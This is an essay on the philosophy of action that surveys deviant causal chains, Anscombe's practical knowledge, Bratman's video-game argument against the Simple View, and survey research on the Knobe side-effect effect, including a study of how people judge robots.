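Harry Frankfurt thought causal theorists were wrong to distinguish an action from a mere movement by what happened before it. He held, in a passage quoted in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, that the question is whether the movements "as they occur are under the person's guidance". Guidance need not involve constant correction. Frankfurt gave the example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill, who may be happy with its speed and direction and do nothing, but is in control because he is ready to steer or brake. The climber had no such control over his fingers as they opened.

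Frankfurt wanted an account that fit animals too. When a spider walks across a table, it directs its legs, and their movements have a purpose. If somebody moved the legs with threads, the spider would not be walking. The same contrast exists between a woman raising her arm and a nurse lifting it for her, and it seems to have nothing to do with intentions or reasons of the kind Davidson discussed. If that is right, a theory built on such reasons can explain at most one sort of action.

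In the gunman's case, guidance explains why pulling the trigger was an action, but not why the killing was unintentional. He did not guide the pigs, but he would not have guided a bullet in flight either. We still need to consider his plan, or how much the result depended on his aim, to distinguish the stampede from an accurate shot.

It is also hard to say what makes guidance the *person's*. When her pupils narrow in bright light, her nervous system keeps adjusting them, but she isn't guiding them. The control must also be direct. The older article gives the example of someone who uses her right arm to push her paralysed left arm along a path. She can correct the left arm's course at every point, but its movement is only an effect of what she does with her right. If "direct" means that no other action comes in between, Sehon's point about muscles applies again.

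Causal theorists have easily borrowed Frankfurt's idea. Kieran Setiya says that when someone performs a basic action, her desire not only causes her behaviour but continues to guide it towards what she desires. This seems the most promising answer to the case of the climber, because his desire unnerved him but then had no influence on what his fingers did. But Setiya's account gives up Frankfurt's claim that guidance is an alternative to a causal theory, and it is not obvious that a spider has desires in the sense required.

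Other philosophers have tried to explain guidance by studying how the brain controls movement. Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie distinguish an intention to do something later, an intention to do it now, and a motor intention, which controls the finer details of the movement. They trace deviance to failures at the level of motor intentions. So even if the climber had intended to let go at that very moment, his nervousness, not a motor intention, would have determined how his fingers opened. Joshua Shepherd instead traces deviance to a failure in the causal pathways that make flexible behaviour possible.

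These accounts fit the climber and the waiter well. They help less with the gunman, because the strange part of his case involves the pigs, and his brain may have controlled his finger normally. It is also unclear whether they explain what action *is* or only how humans manage it. Davidson doubted that we could tell, before the conditions were complete, whether they would be an analysis or an empirical law. An empirical answer would be enough to explain what went wrong in the climber, but it would be a poor definition of action if there could be agents whose movements were controlled in a quite different way.

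### Resentment speaking

David Velleman thinks something would be missing even if one of these repairs worked. In 1992 he described what he called the standard story of action, in which a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the body to move. He objected that nobody in this story does anything. Events inside a person cause other events, but the person is only the place where they happen. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* calls this the problem of disappearing agents.

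Velleman's example is a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had built up over several weeks into a decision to end the friendship, and that this decision had made his replies sharper. His desires caused a decision, and the decision caused him to carry it out, as in the standard story. Yet he may well feel that his resentment was speaking rather than him.

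The example matters because the repairs that work for the climber don't seem to help here. The man's insults, unlike a nervous twitch, responded to what his friend said, and he presumably could have stopped. Something still seems to be missing, and Velleman thinks it is the man's own participation.

Believers in agent causation would bring the person back as a cause in his own right. Velleman wanted to avoid this, and proposed instead that some mental state plays the part of the agent. He suggested a desire to act in accordance with reasons, which adds its force to whichever motive seems to provide the best reasons. This desire never supported the resentful man's decision. But a critic can ask why this desire should count as the man himself when his other desires did not.

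Davidson had already answered a cruder version of this complaint from Melden, who argued that if desires caused our movements, each of us would be a "helpless victim" of what went on inside us. Davidson asked why a cause should make anyone a victim when it is that person's own reason for acting. On his view, a person takes part in an action by having reasons and acting on them, so those reasons are not outside forces acting on him. In the same way, Steward's printer prints the page even though moving parts inside it help cause the page to come out.

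This seems enough to answer the claim that the agent disappears whenever events cause behaviour. It doesn't deal with the resentful man, whose reasons were his own, but he did insult his friend and would owe an apology. His case is better evidence that people can be more or less wholehearted in what they do than that a causal theory leaves out action altogether.

### Asparagus and avocados

George Wilson and Scott Sehon think that we explain an action by giving its goal, not its cause. For example, Larry went to the barber *in order to* get a haircut. They hold that we can't reduce such teleological explanations to causal ones. Their view easily handles the climber, who did not loosen his hold in order to be rid of the weight, or for any other purpose.

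To meet Davidson's challenge, Löhrer and Sehon must say what makes the haircut Larry's goal and the cream soda not. They appeal to what would have happened in different circumstances. In the Encyclopedia's version of their example, Mary eats some asparagus, which is healthy and delicious. She would still have eaten it if it weren't delicious, but not if it weren't healthy, so she ate it for her health. Similarly, Larry would still have gone to Gus if the cream soda had run out, but not if he had just had his hair cut. According to Löhrer and Sehon, such facts depend on the behaviour's purpose, not its causes.

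Löhrer thinks this produces a stalemate. He uses an example from Mele in which a man, Al, mows his lawn one morning. Mowing then suits Al's schedule and would also let him get revenge on a neighbour who woke him by mowing at dawn, but he does it for only one of these reasons. The causal theorist says that one reason caused the mowing, while the teleologist says that Al directed the mowing at one goal. Löhrer argues that neither can use the example to refute the other without independent evidence.

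Causal theorists often reply that a goal of someone's behaviour is just a goal she has that causes the behaviour in the right way. *Wilson’s teleological alternative to causalism* observes that Davidson would probably regard Wilson's view as an early stage of the causal theory, not a replacement for it. But the analysis needs the phrase "in the right way" to deal with cases like the climber's, and a teleologist can fairly refuse to accept the analysis until somebody explains the phrase.

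Another reply is that the test of what would have happened otherwise can give the wrong answer. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational*, describes a shopper who goes to the supermarket for avocados, which are 30 per cent cheaper on Thursdays. He is also running out of Greek yogurt, but he doesn't think of it. If the discount had been cancelled, he would have checked his list, noticed the yogurt and gone anyway. So he went only for the avocados, but he would have gone to the supermarket even without that reason.

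Capraru is arguing against Fritts, whose *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations* gives her own non-causal answer to Davidson's challenge. But the example is also a problem for anyone who uses Löhrer and Sehon's test to decide every case. They could reply that such facts are only evidence of a person's purpose and that evidence can mislead, but then they have not explained what having the purpose consists in. Backup causes raise the same problem for causal theorists who hold the simple theory that A causes B whenever B would not have happened without A.

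Capraru thinks that opponents of the causal theory have met Davidson's original challenge but face a new one. People often do what they have reason to do, and we can predict their behaviour from their reasons much better than by chance. If reasons don't influence what people do, this looks like an enormous coincidence. Wilson says it is a fundamental fact about agency that people don't try to do things unless they see some goal in doing them, but Capraru finds it hard to believe that human rationality is a basic fact about the universe. If someone eats a whole meringue pie after a sleepless night and eats sensibly once he has slept, he has become rational again because he slept.

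This argument shows that reasons, or something closely connected with them, must be among the causes of behaviour, but not that acting for a reason consists in the reason causing the action. According to Capraru, Wilson has hinted that reasons may well cause actions, and mainly wanted to deny that this is what we mean when we explain actions by reasons. Capraru answers that it would then be puzzling why the reasons people act on always turn out to be causes too. A teleologist might reply that a purpose could hardly guide someone's behaviour without affecting it.

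The climber case raises a similar problem for both sides. If he had not wanted to get rid of the weight, his hand would not have opened, so a crude version of the asparagus test counts his letting go as something he did for that purpose. To exclude it, the teleologist has to ask what the climber would have done with a sticky rope or a safety latch, as Peacocke and Bishop did. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, sees a stalemate here too. He finds that causal theorists lack a causal account of what makes a chain deviant, and that teleologists have trouble with what would have happened in other circumstances.

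The two kinds of explanation may be compatible. In *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Stoutland argues against Sehon that many everyday explanations of behaviour are causal, though in a different sense from those of physical science. Abraham Roth, whose view the older article describes, points to feedback in biology. When we say that an organism did something because it needed warmth, we may mean both that the need triggered the behaviour and that meeting the need was its goal. Getting up to shut a window because you are cold fits this pattern, but so does shivering, which is not an action.

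## A man pumping poisoned water, and knowing what one is doing

A woman who shuts a window and a woman who shivers may both say they do so because they are cold, but the first is giving her reason for acting while the second is only explaining what makes her body shake. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe based her account of intentional action on this difference. She held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in a special sense, in which the answer, "if positive, gives a reason for acting" (quoted in Frey 2023).

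Someone who is doodling may answer the question "Why?" with "for no particular reason", and the question still applies to her. But Anscombe thought that if nobody could ever give any other answer, there would be no such question and no intentional action.

### At the pump

Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping water that he knows is poisonous into the cistern that supplies a house. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, he says that he is operating the pump. If we keep asking why, he says that he is pumping water, then that he is filling the cistern, then that he is poisoning the people in the house, and finally that he wants to kill them and so bring about world peace.

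The answers up to the poisoning all describe what he is already doing. He is not yet bringing about world peace, and may never do so. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that such answers about the future express only the intention with which he acts.

Each thing he mentions is a means to the next, so his answers put the descriptions of his action in order. The descriptions can be linked in reverse order with the word "by", as they were for the man at the light switch. He poisons the household by filling the cistern, fills the cistern by pumping water, and so on.

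Other true descriptions of what someone is doing have no place in this order. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* discusses her example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that his saw is squeaking. If somebody asks why he is making that noise, he will say, "I was not aware I was doing that." He is rejecting the question, which shows that he is not making the noise intentionally. The man at the pump could say the same about poisoning people if he did not know the water was poisoned. He would then be filling the cistern intentionally but not poisoning anyone intentionally, though his movements and the danger to the people in the house would be the same.

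Anscombe also asked when we can say that someone does one thing in order to bring about another. Suppose somebody tells the man that his pumping won't poison the people in the house, because the pipe to it is shut. If he accepts this, he can no longer claim to be pumping in order to poison them, though he might keep pumping for exercise. But this test doesn't meet Davidson's challenge, because Larry's haircut and his cream soda both pass it.

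### A shopper and a detective

The man at the pump knows what he is doing under each description he gives in his answers. Anscombe called this practical knowledge, and held that he has it "without observation". We have to look at a board to find out what someone else is writing on it, but the writer doesn't. Looking is often not enough to tell us what someone else is doing. Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, gives the example of a man tapping his foot, who may be following some music or sending a coded message to the tenant downstairs.

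We also usually know the position of our limbs without looking, but Anscombe thought practical knowledge extends much further. The man at the pump knows that he is filling a cistern, which is a fact about water and pipes. She held that there is only one thing for him to know, because what he does *is* what happens. According to Kneer, she called "mad" the account on which he knows two things, what he intends and what is happening, and needs to look only to find out the second. Özaltun, in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, likewise argues that Anscombe took practical knowledge to extend all the way to what happens. The man and a bystander can know the same fact in different ways, just as a person can know that a ball is round by touch or by sight.

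Anscombe also said, in a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", whereas ordinary knowledge has to fit the facts. To show the difference, she imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct his notes. But if the man bought margarine when his own list had "butter" on it, changing the list would not fix the mistake. The mistake is in his performance, so he has to change what he bought.

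David Velleman called the idea that this knowledge causes its object "causally perverse and epistemically mysterious". Richard Moran has suggested, less mysteriously, that Anscombe meant what Aristotelians call a formal cause, which makes something the kind of thing it is, whereas an efficient cause brings it about. The man's understanding of what he is doing makes it an intentional poisoning, but need not be an earlier event that sets his arm moving. Here Anscombe differs from the causal theory, though philosophers dispute whether she thought that practical knowledge also brings actions about. Her account easily explains why the climber did not let go intentionally, since he presumably learned that his hand was opening only when he felt the rope slip.

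It is harder to see how this can be knowledge if the facts may fail to match it. Anscombe considered the complaint that it would be a "funny sort of knowledge". The best answer is probably that if the man turns the wrong handle, he doesn't know that he is filling the cistern, because he isn't filling it, but he needs to correct what he is doing rather than his idea of what to do. This answer fits slips but not every failure. If the water is escaping through a crack in the pipe, there is nothing wrong with the man's pumping, and his mistake was to believe that the pipe was sound.

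### Ten carbon copies

Anscombe held that nobody can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. The reply "I was not aware I was doing that" gives this claim only weak support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people use such expressions to say they had no idea at all, so the reply shows at most that an intentional action can't be *completely* outside the agent's awareness. Besides, anyone who asks the man why he is pumping also tells him that he is pumping.

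Will Small and Ben Wolfson have a better argument, which Piñeros Glasscock sets out in *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity* before attacking its conclusion. A stone that is rolling to the bottom of a hill will get there unless something interferes. A stone flicked just hard enough to move a few centimetres isn't rolling to the bottom. Similarly, if Ann is walking to the shop, it will be no accident if she gets there, because she has a plan for getting there and knows how to carry it out. So Ann has a true belief that she is walking to the shop, and it is no accident that the belief is true, which makes it look very much like knowledge.

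For many years, though, most philosophers thought that Davidson had refuted Anscombe's claim with a single example. A man wants ten copies of what he is writing, so he puts carbon paper between the sheets and presses hard. He does not believe "with any confidence" that he is succeeding. But Davidson thought that if the man is in fact producing ten legible copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally.

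Michael Thompson replies by distinguishing doing something from having done it. A woman can be crossing the road even if she turns back halfway, so she can know that she is crossing it without knowing that she will reach the other side. The copier can normally check his pages, and if only five are legible he can make five more. Checking and redoing pages are part of making ten copies, and he can know throughout that he is making them. But if he has only one chance, perhaps because he is in a copying tournament, Thompson compares his attempt to buying a lottery ticket. We can call it intentional if he succeeds, but it isn't the sort of action Anscombe was writing about.

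Thompson seems to be right about the copier who can try again, but the comparison with a lottery is less convincing. A copier with one chance may be strong and experienced but pessimistic. If he would succeed nine times out of ten, his success is hardly luck, even though he doesn't believe he will succeed. In *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, Kirley (2022) also argues that the distinction between doing and having done does not save Anscombe's claim.

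Kneer defends her differently, by arguing that the pessimist does know. An exam candidate who reliably gives the right answer may know it even if she feels unsure, and a copier who reliably makes ten copies may know that he is making them. Someone who wanted exactly 57 legible copies from a stack of 100 sheets would need luck, so if she got them, she would not have known she was making them, nor would she have made them intentionally. This explains why knowledge and intentional action so often go together, since both depend on the agent's reliability. But Kneer has to say that the copier believes, with low confidence, that he is succeeding. If the copier thinks he is probably failing, it would be more natural to say that he believes he is failing.

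Kneer also points out that Thompson's distinction doesn't suit every verb. A swimmer who turns back after a few strokes was never crossing the Channel, so it seems that nobody can know she is crossing it until she arrives. Kneer's solution is that once she arrives, we can truly say she knew she was crossing it. Similarly, if Frank had good grounds yesterday for thinking today would be sunny, and it is, we can say he knew it would be.

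### Broken cisterns and a tired arm

John Schwenkler returns to the pump for his counterexample. A man is filling one of many cisterns in order to poison a household. He knows several of them are broken, but not which. The one he is filling happens to be sound. If somebody asks why he is filling it, he can give his reason, so he is filling it intentionally. But the most he could honestly say is that he *thinks* he is filling it, since he would have believed the same thing at a broken cistern.

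This is a stronger case than Davidson's, because the man is in full control of the pumping. A defender of Anscombe could say the man was lucky to be at a sound cistern, but luck in finding an opportunity doesn't usually make an action unintentional. A burglar who happens to choose the only house in the street with an open window still climbs in intentionally.

Piñeros Glasscock's own argument against Anscombe doesn't depend on intuitions about unusual cases. It adapts an argument by Timothy Williamson, and it assumes that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been wrong. Philosophers call this condition safety. Suppose that the man at the pump tires so gradually that he never notices a change from one second to the next. At noon he is plainly pumping water intentionally, and by one o'clock he is only leaning on the handle. The argument then goes roughly like this:

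1. Whenever he is pumping intentionally, he knows that he is.
2. If he knows this at one second, he is still pumping intentionally at the next. Otherwise he would have nearly the same confidence a second later and be wrong, so his belief could easily have been wrong and was not knowledge.
3. He is pumping intentionally at noon.

It follows, second by second, that he is still pumping intentionally at one o'clock, which is false. Piñeros Glasscock rejects the first premise, Anscombe's claim, so at some point the man must be pumping intentionally without knowing it.

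A defender of Anscombe could instead deny that practical knowledge has to be safe, but it would then be less clear why we should call it knowledge. *Comment on action and luminosity*, a 2018 post on the Blog of the APA, raises a more interesting doubt about arguments like Williamson's. They assume that finding out whether something is true doesn't affect whether it is true, which may not hold for actions. If the tired man asked himself whether he was still pumping, he might well start pumping properly again.

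In *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, Beddor and Pavese defend a weaker condition, that the man must know he is pumping but need not know he is doing so *intentionally*. This could leave a margin for error. If his pumping stops being intentional a little before it stops altogether, his belief that he is pumping will be safe for as long as the pumping is intentional. But as Piñeros Glasscock mentions, people can do some things only intentionally, such as greeting someone or getting married, and it is hard to see where the margin would come from in those cases.

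### A basketball player in the dark

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that survey results support Davidson's verdict on the carbon copier, but the survey it cites did not ask about that case. Vekony, Mele and Rose, in *Intentional Action Without Knowledge*, left it out because many of the people they wanted to ask would not have known what carbon copies were.

They gave 250 American adults stories about skilled shots instead. In one, Andy, who makes 92 per cent of his free throws, releases the ball just as lightning cuts the power. He can't see or hear whether it goes in, but it does. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants tended to agree that the players in these stories had made their shots intentionally (5.06 on average) and to disagree that they knew they were making them (2.38). Another 250 people read about habits, such as a woman locking her front door while thinking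 about the day ahead. The averages were 4.88 for acting intentionally and 3.32 for knowing.

These results are evidence against Anscombe's claim, at least as an account of how people ordinarily talk, but Andy is not an ideal test. He had already done his part when the lights went out, and he didn't know whether it had worked. Pavese, in *Factive Mindreading in the Folk Psychology of Action*, adds that participants may have thought he did know that he was aiming and throwing in order to score. The survey did not ask about this.

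Other surveys suggest that knowledge does matter. In one story from *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor, 2023), Alvin wants to congratulate whoever got a promotion. He wrongly believes Ed got it, and sends the message to an address he wrongly believes is Ed's. Susan got the promotion and the address is hers, so the message reaches the right person by luck. In another version, Alvin is right about both the promotion and the address. Across three such stories, 478 people rated how strongly they agreed that the person had acted intentionally, from -50 to 50. The average was 43.06 when the person was right and -9.82 when the person succeeded only by luck.

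In a later experiment, a spy has to send a signal at exactly four o'clock. She relies on a clock that has stopped but happens to show the right time. Participants tended to deny that she knew it was four (-12.15) but to agree that she intentionally sent the signal at four (13.88). They agreed much more strongly when the clock was working (44.24). So people are less willing to call an action intentional when the agent lacks relevant knowledge, but they may still do so.

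All these surveys may share a flaw. According to Florida State University, a study by Renee Rushing and Romy Vekony found that people will say someone did something intentionally even when she didn't do it at all. Rushing and Vekony conclude that asking people directly whether an action was intentional is probably unreliable.

### Reading it off the dashboard

Davidson thought that an agent must know what she is doing under at least *one* description, and the carbon copier knows that he is writing. Kieran Setiya and Velleman have proposed that acting intentionally requires belief rather than knowledge, but this doesn't obviously help, since the copier seems to lack the belief too. Pavese proposes that an agent must know he is taking certain means to his end, and the copier does know that he is pressing hard in order to make ten copies.

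Hornsby says that people who act intentionally know at least what they are *trying* to do. Landry's patient presumably knew what he was trying to do even while the doctor held his arm down. This condition requires so little that most of the counterexamples don't refute it, but it leaves out Anscombe's most striking idea, that we can know about events in the outside world without observing them.

Sarah Paul describes a case that may cause trouble even for modest conditions. A driver signals a left turn out of habit, without realising it. Defenders of such a condition could say that she knows unconsciously that she is signalling. But in Paul's case the driver can find out only by looking at the dashboard, which would be strange if she already knew. Perhaps people only *normally* know what they are doing intentionally. Piñeros Glasscock compares this to perception, which normally, but not always,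 gives us knowledge.

We still need to explain how people have this knowledge when they do. A thought about what one will do can make itself true without being knowledge. Someone may trip partly because he thinks he is going to trip, but he didn't know that he would. Paul thinks we infer what we are doing from our intentions, which we know and reliably carry out. She says these inferences can be fast, automatic and unconscious, which would explain why we don't notice making them.

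Landry's patient fits this account well. He could neither see nor feel his arm, so his mistaken belief that it had moved can't have come from observing it, and plausibly came from his intention. But this doesn't show that he *inferred* the belief, and people with normal feeling may know what they are doing in some other way. Critics of Paul's view also object that it makes people spectators of their own actions. If the man at the pump has to work out that he is pumping, he seems to know this much as a well-informed bystander does. Paul can answer that the man starts from his own intention, which he knows in a way a bystander doesn't.

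### Caught at the pump

Thompson's reply to Davidson depends on the difference between doing something and having done it, and some of Anscombe's followers think this difference shows what actions are. The man at the pump can say, "I am moving the lever because I am pumping water, and I am pumping water because I am poisoning the people in the house." But it would be odd for him to say, "I have moved the lever because I have poisoned them." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this sounds as if he had promised to move the lever if he killed them. So it seems that only something in progress can have the kind of explanation that answers Anscombe's question, which would make actions processes and not completed events.

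The argument from tenses is not conclusive. "He moved the lever because he wanted to poison them" explains a completed action, and it is the kind of explanation Davidson had in mind. We also may not need a separate category for things in progress, since a battle is an event even while the soldiers are still fighting it. Thompson, whose ideas inspired the argument, himself denies that actions are processes, if processes are particular things in their own right.

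But suppose the police arrest the man before any of the water reaches the house. We would naturally say that he was poisoning the household and knew it. It is not obvious how Davidson's analysis of the buttered toast would apply here, because no event of poisoning took place.

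## A chairman's side effect and two video games, and which results are intentional

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues against what he calls the Simple View, that anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it. The view seems obvious, and it fits the man at the pump, who intends to poison the household and is doing so intentionally. Bratman's counterexample is a player who takes on two video games at once.

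In each game the player has to guide a missile into a target. He is good at such games, but these are difficult, and he doubts that he will hit either target. He plays one game with each hand. He also knows that if he is about to hit both targets at the same moment, the machines will shut down, so he can hit either target but not both. There is a reward for hitting one, and he thinks that playing both games raises his chances enough to be worth the risk of a shutdown. He hits target 1, in just the way he was trying to. Bratman's argument then goes like this:

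1. The player hits target 1 intentionally. He wanted to hit it, adjusted his aim by watching it, and succeeded through skill.
2. If the Simple View is true, he intended to hit target 1.
3. He tried just as hard to hit target 2, with as much skill and as little confidence. So if he intended to hit target 1, he also intended to hit target 2.
4. He knew that he couldn't hit both, and it is irrational to intend two things that one knows one can't both do.
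5. But he wasn't being irrational, since trying both games was a sensible way to go after the reward.

So he didn't have both intentions. Since he had either both or neither, he had neither, and he hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it.

### Plans that have to fit together

The fourth step depends on what intentions are for. Bratman thinks they are parts of plans. A settled plan, such as the one for a holiday in Daytona Beach, lets a person coordinate what she does now with what she will do later and with what other people do. This works only if she could carry out the whole plan in the world as she believes it to be, so her intentions have to be consistent with one another and with her beliefs.

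Desires don't have to meet this standard. Bratman says he might want to play basketball and finish his paper today, knowing that he can't do both. That isn't irrational, but *intending* to do both would be.

Some philosophers, including Grice, make the stronger claim that intending to do something requires believing that you will do it. This would refute the Simple View more quickly, since Davidson's carbon copier acts intentionally without believing that he is succeeding. But Bratman doubts that intending requires this belief. He might intend to stop at a bookshop on his way home while knowing that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" on his bicycle and may forget. He would still plan to stop, even though he doesn't believe that he will.

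We also can't say that intending requires only a belief that success is more likely than not. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of finishing a report today and, independently, a 60 per cent chance of repairing her car. Her chance of doing both is 36 per cent. On this proposal she could intend to do each but not to do both, though the point of having intentions is that we can combine them into larger plans.

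### Trying for both targets

A defender of the Simple View could say that the player intentionally hit *one of the two targets*, and that he also intended to do this. Bratman agrees that this would be right if the player had fired a single shot at two targets too close together to aim at separately. But here the player guided his attempt at each target separately, and he stopped trying to hit target 1 because he saw that he had hit that very target.

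A more promising defense of the view appeals to trying. On Ludwig's account, anyone who tries to do something intends to do it. If so, the player intended to hit each target, and since he was plainly being reasonable, conflicting intentions can't always be irrational. Bratman replies that the player needed only to *try* to hit each target, and so could have intended only to try. But a defender can ask why it is sensible to try to do two things that one can't both do, if it is foolish to intend both.

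The best answer is that an intention does more than start an attempt. If the player intended to hit target 1 the way he intends to go home afterwards, he would treat the matter as settled and rule out whatever conflicted with it, including hitting target 2, but he does neither. Bratman adds that people generally revise their intentions when they notice a conflict between them, whereas the player has no reason to revise anything.

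Holguín and Lederman give a different case of trying without intending. A woman is playing chess against a friend who has a 99 per cent chance of winning. Losing would devastate him, but so would noticing that she wasn't trying her hardest. She doesn't care about winning, so her best option is to try as hard as she can and expect to lose. It would be strange to say that she intends to beat him.

Someone could instead reject Bratman's idea of what an intention is. *Disjunctivism about Intending* denies that intending is a planlike state. It holds that someone who acts with the intention of doing a thing is either doing it intentionally or performing some kind of failed intentional doing, and that the two cases share no state of intention. The player would then be hitting target 1 intentionally and failing to hit target 2, and would not have two mental states that could be inconsistent. But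 we would still need to explain why it is a mistake to plan on both playing basketball and finishing a paper when there is time for only one.

Bratman's argument therefore seems to succeed if an intention is a state that settles what a person will do. It is weaker against someone who uses "intend" to mean "aim", since the player aimed at both targets.

### A novice's bull's-eye

Bratman replaces the Simple View with a looser connection. He thinks that people who act intentionally typically intend *something*, though it need not be what they do intentionally. In cases like the player's, he suggests that a person does something intentionally if, roughly:

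- he wants to do it, and for that reason intends to try;
- he does it in the course of carrying out that intention;
- he does it in the way he was trying to do it; and
- his success depends, in an appropriate way, on his skills.

The condition about skill deals with lucky successes. Suppose a man who has never held a dart before throws one at the bull's-eye and hits it. He was trying to hit it, and unlike the gunman whose shot stampeded the pigs, he succeeded in the way he had planned. Still, most of us would call it a fluke and would hesitate to say that he hit the bull's-eye intentionally.

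It is hard to say how much skill an intentional success requires. Success need not be likely, since Bratman's player may miss more often than he hits. Perhaps the person's skill has to make a large enough difference to his chances. If so, some players' hits will be neither clearly intentional nor clearly lucky.

The condition also seems to matter less when the result is bad. Suppose the novice picks up a rifle for the first time, shoots at a man across a field in order to kill him, and by a fluke hits him in the heart. We would hardly call the killing unintentional just because he is a poor shot. Yet he had no more control over the bullet than over the dart. If we judge the two cases differently, our judgment probably depends on something other than his aim and skill, such as our interest in holding him responsible.

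### Heirloom shoes

Bratman thinks this interest does influence which actions we call intentional. He imagines running a marathon in shoes that he knows the race will wear down. He doesn't look for ways to wear them down or adjust his running to make sure it happens, as he would if he intended to. But if the shoes were a family heirloom and he thought about the damage as he ran, Bratman would say he wears them down intentionally, though he still doesn't intend to.

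Bratman quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that we can't escape responsibility for bad results we foresaw by saying that we didn't want them. Bratman proposes that our concern with responsibility affects what we count as *intentional* but should not affect what we say a person *intends*. If it affected both, we would credit people with intentions that played no part in their planning, and "intention" would become much less useful for explaining what they do.

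Other philosophers thought it was always wrong to call a side effect intentional. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a public park in Manhattan about this. In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe explains that a side effect is a result that someone knows her behaviour will bring about but that is not her purpose in acting.

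### A chairman who doesn't care

Knobe gave each person one of two stories at random. In the first, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The second story is nearly identical, but with "help" in place of "harm".

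Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. In both stories, the chairman foresaw the effect and said he didn't care about it.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a military story. A lieutenant sends a squad to the top of a hill, not caring at all what happens to the soldiers. When the order put them in the line of fire, 77 per cent said that he had done so intentionally, compared with 30 per cent when it took them out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the effect was bad, but only 1.4 for praise when it was good. Knobe suggested that this gap between blame and praise might explain why people called the bad effects intentional more often than the good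 ones.

Alfred Mele, who had held that people never bring about side effects intentionally, withdrew the claim after seeing an earlier version of Knobe's paper. But Knobe did not think ordinary usage settles whether side effects can be intentional, since people might be wrong to call them that.

His samples were small, but the result has held up well. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the chairman stories to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. Of these, 90.5 per cent called the harm intentional and 7.5 per cent called the benefit intentional, an even larger difference than he had found. The effect was stronger among managers and weaker among first-generation immigrants and members of religious communities, while personality made no detectable difference. These group comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct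 for how many they made.

An Iranian study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Measuring the Replicability of the Knobe Effect"), used a variety of scenarios and did not find Knobe's pattern in any of them. The effect may therefore not be universal, though there is strong evidence for it elsewhere.

### Blame, norms and feelings

One explanation is that people don't really believe the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but say he did because "he didn't do it intentionally" would sound like an excuse. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood tested this by asking people whether they agreed that the chairman didn't intentionally harm the environment, but knowingly harmed it and deserved blame. People agreed with this about as much as others agreed that the chairman in the second story didn't intentionally help the environment. People seemed to no longer need to call the harm intentional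 once they could blame him in another way.

Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, point out that people may have agreed with this long statement because of its second half. They asked 67 people to rank four statements, covering every combination of whether the harm was intentional and whether the chairman was knowingly responsible for it. About 52 per cent ranked first the statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and was responsible, while 21 per cent chose the statement that he was responsible but had not harmed it intentionally. In a second study, with 250 people, seeing a statement beside the alternatives rather than alone made no significant difference. If participants had been calling the harm intentional only to blame the chairman, they should have done so less when the alternatives gave them another way to blame him.

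Other explanations accept that people mean what they say. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the psychologists Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo think what matters is whether the agent violates a norm, which need not be a moral one. This is somewhat plausible, because someone who goes ahead despite a norm reveals more about himself than someone who does what everyone expects.

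*Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* proposes that emotion leads people to call bad side effects intentional, while considering what is statistically normal leads them to deny that good ones are. But *Cold Side-Effect Effect* argues that emotion does not explain the link between people's moral judgments and their judgments about intention.

Some cognitive scientists have a simpler idea, that people call a result intentional to the extent that it depended on how much the agent wanted it or wanted to avoid it. This explains the asymmetry, because if the chairman had cared enough about the environment, he would have cancelled the harmful programme, but he would have gone ahead with the helpful one however much he cared, since it was profitable anyway. But a runner who cared enough about an ordinary pair of shoes would also have stayed at home, and it is less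 natural to say that he wears them down intentionally.

The results of Schmidt-Petri and colleagues mean that an explanation of the effect has to allow for the people who don't show it at all. They also conclude from the differences between groups that no single explanation is right. This goes too far, since a single process could affect some people more strongly than others.

The findings fit Bratman's view that people can bring about side effects intentionally, and that this is connected to responsibility. But *Moral judgment as information processing* reports that people are also more likely to say that the harmful chairman *intended* the result, *decided to* bring it about and was *in favour of* it. If so, ordinary speakers don't keep their judgments about what someone intends separate from their concern with responsibility, as Bratman thinks they should. He could answer that explaining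 behaviour requires a stricter notion of intention, but he would then be improving on everyday usage rather than describing it.

### A robot in the chairman's place

*You Did That on Purpose!* tested whether people judge machines in the same way, comparing a human, a humanoid robot and an android (a robot made to look more like a person). People called bad side effects more intentional than good ones when the agent was the human or the android, but not when it was the humanoid robot. The researchers suggest that the effect matters more as robots become more humanlike. If so, the badness of the result can't explain the effect alone, since a result can be equally bad whichever agent produces it.

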